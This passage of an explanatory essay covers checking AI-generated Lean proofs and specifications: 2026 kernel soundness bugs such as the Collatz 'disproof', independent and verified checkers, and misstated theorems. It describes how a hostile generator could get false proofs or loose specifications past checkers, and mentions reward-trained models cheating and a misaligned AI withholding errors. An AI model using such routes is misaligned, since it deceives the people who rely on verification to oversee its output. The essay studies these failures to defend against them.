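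Even the short version hasn't made the argument understandable yet. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof for human readers. The guide's second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 numbered assumptions that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians can rely on the kernels to know whether the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have an understandable explanation of why. The case is encouraging for the use of untrusted generators because someone who only needs an output to meet its specification doesn't need that explanation.

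It is much less informative about policies. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about numbers, which Lean defines completely, so there is no world model that could be wrong. Its specification was also ready before Claude began. If a policy generator submitted an equally long proof that a policy keeps an electricity grid stable, the same kernels could check it just as well, and Buzzard's last three questions would need no change. But his first would become much harder, because people would have to decide what "stable" should mean and take measurements to find out whether the theorem's equations describe the actual grid.

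### The cost of checking

Finding a long proof is expensive. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents took 11 days in August 2026 to write a Lean proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so the agents only had to translate known mathematics. They wrote 13 million lines and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that a customer would pay $300,000 for that many tokens from a comparable Anthropic model, though Anthropic's own costs may have been quite different.

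Compiling such a proof also takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Checking an export takes much less computation than compiling the proof. Sutherland's export of the Riemann proof is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to 61.6 gigabytes. The con-leche checker can check it in under four minutes, using 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. That is at most four hours of processor time, whereas the verified checker took 2,608 days to check the Pythagorean triples result. Users don't have to trust Sutherland's download, because they can compile the small challenge file themselves and the checker will reject any export that doesn't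 prove it. The generator, or anyone else with a large machine, can therefore do the heavy work of compiling the full proof.

De Moura, the creator of Lean, wrote in October 2026 that checking with external kernels does not scale to the projects people now have in mind. One existing project has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. If a billion-line library had the same export size per line as the Riemann proof, its export file would be about 3.5 terabytes. De Moura wants more compact export files and incremental checking, which would avoid rechecking everything after each addition.

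The Fermat project shows why incremental checking needs care. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents split the work into about 30,000 smaller theorems and wrote their statements. Several of these statements were false at first, which could have wasted effort but not corrupted the result, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. The agents' shared platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the other theorems its proof used. It marked Fermat's Last Theorem "Proved" once every theorem it depended on had a proof.

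Separate checks of this kind can all succeed without proving anything. If the proof of theorem *A* uses theorem *B*, and the proof of *B* uses *A*, each proof is valid if the other theorem is assumed, but neither theorem has been established. This can't happen in an ordinary Lean library, because the kernel takes the declarations in order and lets each one use only those before it. The platform kept track of the order outside the kernel, so this bookkeeping became part of the trusted base.

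One of the Claude agents pointed this out to the project's readers within half an hour of the final theorem being marked "Proved", and described the recheck still to come. The recheck would fetch all the theorems again, compile them elsewhere, and confirm that each proof matched its statement and used only the standard axioms and the theorems it listed. It would also confirm that no theorem depended on itself, even indirectly. The version Anthropic later released passed both Comparator and nanoda.

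## Can the generator get a false proof accepted?

All the checks on the Riemann proof depended on the kernels being sound. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its release history, and Breitner, who works on Lean's proof checkers, recalls very few in the years before 2026. Then AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and in the months before the proof's release, people repeatedly found errors in Lean's official kernel, most of them with the help of AI.

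One soundness bug usually lets an attacker prove any theorem. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. In the water-tank example, the checker rejected the policy with a threshold of 9.5 because it could raise the level to 10.5, which is more than 10. But 10.5 equals 10.5 × 1, and if 1 equals 0, that is 10.5 × 0, or 0. Since 0 is below 10, the policy that overflows the tank now has a formal proof of safety. Lean has a statement called *False*, which no consistent system can prove. People who test kernels look for a proof of *False* because every other statement follows from it. The bug that the generator exploits therefore doesn't have to be related to its task.

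### The flaws of 2026

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, presents a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify, a tool for vetting Lean proofs. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a hostile program could use this flaw only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct methods of attack. The flaw did not affect Comparator's users because Comparator keeps submitted code away from the kernel.

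The next flaw did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, a developer of the verified proof checker Candle, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a number that doesn't reach 1. Kumar produced his "disproof" with AI assistance. It left no step blank, and it passed both the official kernel and nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust.

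Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) writes that the developers had a fix ready within an hour, and that the proof had relied on two unrelated errors. The official kernel did not check the types of certain arguments when a proof declared a new kind of data. Nanoda did check them, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and failed to verify a name when a proof took one component out of a compound object. Kumar's proof put an expression in the arguments that the official kernel did not check, and the old nanoda checked that expression but accepted it because of its own error.

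Jeremy Chen had already reported the error in nanoda, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the error in the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models capable of finding such bugs had just become available to everyone.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from these weeks. Five fixed confirmed soundness bugs, and the rest dealt with possible or harmless errors or added precautions. Two of the five bugs, including the Collatz flaw, could let a false proof through Comparator if the user ran no other checker.

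In August, Selsam searched again with OpenAI's internal models and found three more flaws that allowed a proof of False, two in the kernel and one in the *runtime*, the code that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that all three needed deliberately constructed input. They would never affect someone writing ordinary Lean, but might affect someone checking proofs from an untrusted source. The table lists the flaws with the most recorded information about other checkers.

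| Lean release with the fix | What was missing or wrong | How other checkers fared |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | A type check on some arguments in declarations of data types (the Collatz flaw) | Nanoda checked this, but an old copy had a different error. Lean4lean had the same flaw. |
| 10 August | Recognising every type that might count as a proposition | Nanoda caught it |
| 14 September | Remembered results about which expressions are equal depended on the order of the questions | Nanoda caught it |
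| 14 September | The kernel answered "not a proposition" when it should have rejected the expression | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean4lean probably does not have the flaw. |
| 14 September | A counter in the runtime could overflow | Kernels built without Lean's runtime were safe |

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura as saying that cases like the Collatz one are "going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs. Brossard also noted that the Lean project offered no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Attackers can learn of a flaw from a public report as soon as users do, and many users take days or weeks to upgrade.

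### Errors outside the kernel

A kernel is a program, and it can go wrong even if its logic is perfect. Gopinathan had found evidence of this in the spring, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on his blog, kirancodes. He tested lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation because Claude, the agent he was using, might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude then used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find some that make it fail.

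About 105.8 million runs over some 19 hours found no memory errors in the verified code, but the unverified archive reader crashed when a file's stated size was impossibly large. The runs also uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, caused by a missing overflow check, that affected every version of Lean up to then. This error did not offer a way to get a false proof accepted, but it was in code that every compiled Lean program depends on. In August, OpenAI's models demonstrated a different runtime overflow that did lead to a proof of False, by corrupting the official kernel's memory.

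Trail of Bits found a different sort of error in September, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean functions have a logical definition and a faster compiled version, and for one text function the two gave different results in an extreme case. A proof can use the result of running compiled code as a fact, so a proof that used both versions could derive a contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, because it accepts whatever follows from the axioms, and Lean records an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code in this way. Listing the false proof's axioms would have revealed the extra one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have used this flaw, since it depends only on the three standard axioms.

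The kernel uses some outside software, including GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 rejects old versions of GMP because bugs in them could produce unsound results in rare cases. The release also limits the size of the numbers that a proof can make the kernel calculate, so that a short proof can't stall it with a number that takes many gigabytes to store.

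Lean's front end also failed to stop the Collatz proof. It would have caught the faulty argument in ordinary source code, but Kumar's proof bypassed it and sent the declaration directly to the kernel, as Lean's facilities for user-written tactics allow. Some people proposed restricting these facilities. De Moura called the idea "misguided", because an attacker could instead write the compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. In his view, soundness can't depend on an untrusted component to block bad declarations, so the kernel has to reject them all itself.

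### What a second checker buys

Lean's developers had long recommended running several checkers, which greatly reduces the risk from accidental errors if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, two checkers will both accept about one in a million, and five will all accept about one in 10^15.

Because the kernels are public, a hostile generator can test faulty proofs on them privately, as often as it likes, and submit only a proof that passes them all. The rarity of such proofs doesn't matter if the generator can find one. The checkers don't need to share a bug, either. The Collatz proof triggered one bug in the official kernel and a different one in nanoda.

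Even if every checker has a bug, the generator has to construct a single false step that all of them accept, each because of its own bug. If only the official kernel accepts one false step and only nanoda accepts another, a proof that contains both will fail in both checkers. Some pairs of bugs can't be combined into a single step, so a second checker makes the attack harder even when it has bugs of its own. But if the bugs can be combined, the costs of finding them add up instead of multiplying. If finding a usable bug in one checker takes $10,000 of computing, finding one in each of five costs about $50,000, plus the work of combining them, which is a modest obstacle compared with odds of one in 10^15.

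Checkers can also share a weakness because of how people wrote them. Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because it translates the official kernel's treatment of data types. Nanoda is a separate implementation in another language, yet it accepted one of the false proofs from August. All these checkers implement the same logic, so if that logic had allowed a contradiction, every correct implementation would have accepted a proof of it.

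In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, another proof assistant, took the Collatz case as evidence against storing proofs for independent checking. He was responding to the claim, which he links to a March 2026 post by de Moura, that a stored proof is a certificate that other programs can check independently. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case the independent checker had also accepted the false proof, and storing complete proofs takes a great deal of memory.

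Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake Selsam had found by then, and in August nanoda caught two more false proofs, which an OpenAI agent had built from a single flaw. De Moura also points out that the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The March claim still holds, but in a weaker form than its readers may have understood. An independent check often works, at least in deliberate tests, but it gives much less protection against an opponent who has studied both checkers, and less still if either is out of date. The official notice in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) included the same point and advised users who might receive malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

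Paulson proposes a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for declaring new kinds of data, and the Collatz flaw was in those rules. In systems such as HOL Light, people derive the same constructions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. Several of the later repairs to Lean's kernel that summer also concerned data types, which supports his view. Breitner thinks that the theory behind this part of the kernel was always plausible, but that its complicated bookkeeping made errors likely. Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic so that checkers are easier to write.

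Paulson also argues that stored proofs are unnecessary. In the design he prefers, which goes back to Robin Milner, the programming language prevents every part of the program except the kernel from creating a theorem, so theorems don't need to be rechecked afterwards. This works well for an honest user, but a hostile generator's program would run in the same process as the kernel, separated from it only by the programming language. Any flaw in the language that breaks this separation would let the generator forge theorems. A stored proof is inert data that a kernel can read in a separate process. For untrusted generators, the best combination would be Paulson's small kernel and a stored proof that other machines can recheck.

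### Tests and sandboxes

Lean's developers responded with better testing, easier rechecking and checkers that are themselves proved correct. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a shared collection of proofs, and by December it covered 36 checkers. The collection includes invalid proofs, some based on the Collatz exploit, so it can expose a checker that accepts invalid proofs, which a test with a well-behaved solver can't do. On the arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page, nanoda rejects all 97 proofs it should reject and accepts 148 of the 150 it should accept, with no wrong verdicts. The arena lists no expected verdict for another 30 tests, because checkers may reasonably disagree about them. A perfect score shows that a checker is free of known errors, but a generator could still get a false proof accepted if it found a new one.

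In October, de Moura announced `lake check`, a command that exports a proof and has the official kernel recheck it in a sandbox. An optional "paranoid" mode adds the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that is meant to stop when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of perhaps giving a wrong verdict. The command makes it easy to do what careful users were already doing by hand, and it keeps the checkers up to date.

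### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner first tried to build what he calls a *verifying* checker. It justifies each step as it takes it, in a simpler logical system, whereas a verified checker comes with one proof that covers everything it will ever do. On 30 July he asked Claude to adapt nanoda in this way, using set theory as the simpler system. After a few weeks the result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he gave it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. One by-product survived, a tool called lean-inductive-models that rebuilds complicated kinds of data from a few basic ones and supplies proofs that the replacements behave correctly. It caught both of the false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built from the flaw in remembered results.

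The verified checker that followed, con-leche, comes with a theorem. As de Moura states it, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type stands for a set, and each expression of that type stands for a member of the set. A statement in Lean is a type, so a proof of it stands for a member of the statement's set. The set for False has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False, however the generator constructs it.

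The theorem rules out programming errors in the checker's algorithm. Since the model covers Lean's rules as con-leche applies them, it also shows that the logic itself is not at fault, which no number of unverified checkers could establish. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave this as a reason for their confidence in the Riemann proof. The guarantee does not slow checking, since con-leche checks Mathlib with 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

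The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, which very few mathematicians seriously doubt. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

A more practical worry is that Claude wrote con-leche's correctness proof and the official Lean kernel checked it only weeks after people had found many flaws in that kernel. If a false step got through, con-leche might have a hole. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, because the known flaws needed carefully constructed input. That argument is weaker against sabotage, but other checkers can examine the same material, and one of them, nanoda, accepts the export of con-leche on the arena's list. Breitner also supervised the work closely, and people can read the statement of the theorem.

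Con-leche is written in Lean, so even if its algorithm is correct, its users depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Gopinathan and OpenAI had both found errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler or runtime has the same bug as Rust's, so running both con-leche and con-ron gives strong protection against compiler and runtime errors.

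| Checker | What people have proved about it | What its users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Nothing | Its code, Lean's logic, the compiler and the runtime |
| Nanoda | Nothing | Its code, Lean's logic and the Rust compiler |
| Lean4lean | Part of its correctness; in August the proof did not yet cover data types | The parts without a proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
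| Con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | Set theory, the kernels that checked this proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Con-ron | It follows con-leche's algorithm | The same set theory and kernels, Aeneas, and the Rust compiler |

Lean4lean shared the Collatz flaw, which verification would have removed. De Moura expects that an attempt to prove the section on data types correct would have failed at the flaw and revealed it. In October he thought the remaining verification work would take a few months. By early December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

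To get a false proof past both con-leche and con-ron, a generator would usually need one file that exploits a flaw in Lean's compiler or runtime and a quite different flaw in Aeneas or in Rust's compiler or runtime. The exception is if the correctness proof has a hole. The argument about adding up the effort of each exploit still applies, but the generator has fewer places to look for flaws, and those places have less to do with proofs. All five checkers also rely on the hardware, which none of these proofs covers.

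### A bet on 48 hours

In September 2026, before con-leche's release, two specialists bet $256 on whether such defences would hold. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

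The specialist who expects a generator to get a false proof accepted has worked on formal methods for about eight years and also works in security. AI companies train their models with proof checkers because a checker gives an automatic and apparently incorruptible reward. He argues that training by reward regularly produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. His experience in security has taught him that nobody can guarantee that a checker is incorruptible. Attackers have used the physics of memory chips to change stored data, and people have written innocent-looking programs for fun that fool expert readers. He concedes that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat, but he expects later cheats to be better hidden.

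His opponent reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative and writes the kind of program that can change how Lean reads a file. He agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some AI will exploit them, but he doubts that a false proof could fool the experts for two days. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to show up elsewhere. For example, the faulty declaration in the Collatz proof produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary source code. The commands that an attacker would need are also rare and conspicuous. Because an exploit of the kernel has to remain in the exported file, experts can load that file safely and examine it for as long as they like.

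His main worry is volume. People can read all of a short false proof, but they could miss a small exploit in a hundred million lines, and AI systems can now write that much. Automatic searches for conspicuous commands would help, but only if someone had thought to search for the right ones.

The Collatz case doesn't settle the disagreement. Gopinathan's report came three days after Kumar's publication, which is longer than 48 hours, but some of that time may have passed before any expert looked closely. The Riemann proof was a fuller test because it met every condition of the bet except being false. It was long, important and written by AI, it passed Comparator, and many experts discussed it. If it had contained a flaw that the kernels missed, those experts would have had to find it in 17 million lines.

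Verified kernels have improved the second specialist's chances of winning since the bet began, because they rule out most of the ways he could lose through a flaw in the checker. He could still lose if the generator produces a correct proof of a statement that does not mean what its readers think. He admits that he gave this possibility less attention than the others.

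## Does the checked statement say what people meant?

A generator can give people a correct proof of the wrong statement without exploiting any flaw in the checker. A sound checker confirms that an output meets the formal specification, but it can't confirm that the specification matches what its writers meant.

In the Xena Project post that set out his four questions, Buzzard gives the example of a two-line Lean definition named "FermatsLastTheorem". It defines the theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. The definition compiles and looks like Fermat's theorem, but Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers and Lean's natural numbers include 0. The Lean statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

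This mistake would probably do little harm, because a sound kernel rejects every proof of a false statement, and the failure would lead people to recheck the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one deliberately. Goldbach conjectured that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis's version requires, in effect, that *p* + *q* − *n* = 0 for some odd primes *p* and *q*. This is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every *n*. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and only 6 was actually equal to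 3 + 3.

### Theorems without their main theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, but Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a different result that Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

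A Lean expert can usually compare a paper with its code easily, but some statements depend on very many definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. The statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines, including the definitions of most of the *sporadic* groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

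He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that a proof exists. If the library defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The proof is therefore good evidence against accidental errors of that kind, but weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that leaves out the difficult groups.

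Errors can also come from the ordinary-language statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, distinguishes three cases. The original statement may be clear and the translation wrong, as with Fermat's theorem. The original may also leave out details that the translator has to supply, or it may not say what its author intended. Translation can reveal such faults. After several attempts to state one of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean, people refined the original problem.

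### Two disputes about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine reported that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

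The dispute that followed was partly about the problem itself. OpenAI's proof relies on a carefully designed external force that pushes the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem statement of 2000 explicitly allows such a force, but that most experts were thinking of a fluid without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled, but thinks the more important problem, the one without the force, is still open.

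Howlett calls this a loophole that the AI found and exploited, though two mathematicians had been openly pursuing the same approach for years. One of them points out that all known fluids are under some external force. OpenAI's system proved a result that fits the official statement. No proof checker could have prevented the disappointment, because the official statement differed from what most mathematicians wanted to know.

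The other dispute concerns the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest theorem in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. A later estimate of the fluid's pressure has a different bound and a different argument in each.

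Neither difference casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They argue that the Lean check does not verify the written proof, so other mathematicians need to scrutinize it as they would any other paper. OpenAI had described its code as formalizing the "results" in its papers, which does not imply that the arguments match step by step.

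A Lean proof can compile even when the informal argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. In a school-level example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, although the polynomial's value there is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the proof compiled. An AI that revises its code until Lean accepts it will repair errors or change the method. The compiled proof still shows that the theorem is true, but it gives no support to the original argument.

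The same limit applies to any explanation a generator supplies with a policy. The checker may prove the policy safe even though the explanation of how it works is wrong, and people might rely on that explanation when deciding where to use the policy.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. No program can solve the halting problem for every case. But such results apply to methods that must work for every possible text, and they do not prevent an expert from recognising that Mathlib's two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.

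### Verified programs that promise nothing

The same difficulty arises with ordinary programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests AI systems on writing program specifications. It divides a specification into a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. If the postcondition is missing or too loose, a verifier can accept a program that gives wrong answers.

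In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each programming problem ten times using another group's published method, in which the model writes its solution in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python.

| Set of problems | Problems | Attempts that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the separate specification |
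|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 228 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The second-to-last column shows that roughly nine in ten of the "verified" programs had no formal requirement on their output. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves some useful things, such as that the program finishes, but it proves nothing about whether the answer is right. The model was not cheating, because the example in its instructions had no postcondition either. The last column is harder to interpret, since a good postcondition need not mention the separate specification, and one that does can still be trivial.

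Requiring a postcondition is not enough either. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition is named "MaxCorrect" but requires only that the output is not negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. A stronger postcondition could require the output to be at least as large as every number in the list, but an output of 1,000 would still satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to be in the list.

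The researchers' own system rejects any program whose postcondition does not use the specification. Yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% on another. Faults in the tests or in the tools that translate Dafny into Rust could explain some of these failures, but loose specifications are an obvious possible cause. One AI agent writes the specification and others write the program and the proof, and all of them use the same model.

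People make these mistakes too. CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean, came with specifications written by people. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems attempt the problems and report anything that made a task impossible. The systems found apparent errors in the specifications of 80 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. Many of these specifications were too loose, for example because they left out what should happen with unusual inputs.

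### When the generator writes the specification

AI is now very good at writing verified programs when people supply the specification. In the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications in Lean, and the model wrote verified programs for 95% of them. But most people who want a program do not have a formal specification, so they may want the AI to write that too. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tests models on both tasks, using 400 problems in four programming languages. It finds that verifiers accept many programs that fail the user's requirements, because a program can meet the model's own specification without meeting those requirements, and that the quality of the specification remained a bottleneck.

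Better models will make fewer honest mistakes. In the audit of CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that seemed valid for 159 of the 161 problems, far more than the people who wrote the originals did. The AI systems made these judgments themselves, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgments. But a misaligned generator could use the same skill to write an incorrect specification that looks right.

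Even when the generator is honest, the errors that remain in its specifications tend to be the dangerous ones, which make the task too easy. Suppose it makes ten mistakes in writing specifications, of which five make the task impossible and five make it easier. The checker will reject every attempt at the impossible tasks, so the generator will correct those mistakes. The other five lead to accepted outputs, so nobody has a reason to look at them again. A system that keeps revising both the specification and the proof until the checker accepts them will therefore drift towards specifications that are too loose.

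A generator that writes the definitions can change what the main statement means without editing it. Suppose people want to prove that a water tank never runs short, and their specification is that the level never falls below 0. The generator defines the level as a natural number of litres, and computes the next level by adding the inflow and subtracting the households' demand. If the tank contains 2 litres, nothing flows in and households demand 5 litres, the result should be −3, which would violate the specification. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0. No natural number is below 0, so every policy meets the specification, including one that never opens the inlet valve. People could miss this because each line of the definition looks reasonable.

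### Fixing the statement in advance

The simplest defence is to prevent the generator from writing or changing the statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on open problems, publishes a Lean statement of each conjecture in advance and counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. This prevents the generator from replacing the statement with an easier one or redefining its terms.

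But Comparator confirms only that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file. Karazoupis's proof passed because the challenge file contained the altered Goldbach conjecture. If the generator also writes the challenge file, comparing the two files provides no protection, so a person who understands the subject has to write the challenge or read it closely.

The statement is much easier to read if it uses definitions that experts have already examined. Mathlib provides these for a large part of mathematics, and people have found many errors in them by trying to prove familiar facts with them. But Mathlib has gaps. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked.

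A statement can be wrong even if every definition in it has been vetted. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, argues that such conjectures are relatively unlikely to be misstated because they need only elementary operations instead of long chains of definitions. This is plausible, but the faulty versions of Fermat's theorem and Goldbach's conjecture are also about whole numbers and use only standard definitions. The errors lie in how the statements combine these definitions, and a reader has to know Lean's conventions to notice them.

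### Testing a specification

A specification can also be tested like a program. *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of 1,006 programming problems, includes correct and incorrect outputs for this purpose. A good postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects every incorrect one. Such a test would have caught the error in "MaxCorrect", which accepts 0 as the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7.

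*MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. If Dafny still accepts the changed program, the specification may be too weak to rule out the fault. Some changes are harmless, however, so the results need interpretation. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out a similar problem with tests that alter a program's output. If the task is to find two numbers in the list 3, 4, 6, 7 that add up to 10, a test might change the answer from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6, which is also correct. The test would then wrongly count the specification's acceptance of the change as a failure. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore treats the share of altered programs that a specification rejects as only a rough guide to its strength.

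Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Other researchers ran automatic tests on CLEVER's 161 specifications and flagged 18 as defective, whereas the later audit identified 80.

People can test the formal statement of an open conjecture by trying to prove or disprove it, even without a list of known wrong answers to check it against. *Formal Conjectures* does this with periodic AI runs, since an unexpectedly easy proof often means the formal statement misstates the conjecture. But a misaligned AI could withhold an error it found, just as it could when comparing two candidate specifications.

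### Stating it twice

Another way to find errors is to have two people or systems write the specification separately, then check whether the versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one version differs from what people meant, or the original request was ambiguous.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with AI models on the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on patients' ages and test results. One model turned the text into a formal condition, and another wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualifies. Dafny then tried to prove that the program always gives the same answer as the condition. When the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, did both jobs, the two versions agreed for 59.3% of the documents that allowed a comparison. The versions from the strongest pair of models agreed for only 34.4% and set incompatible limits for 42.7%.

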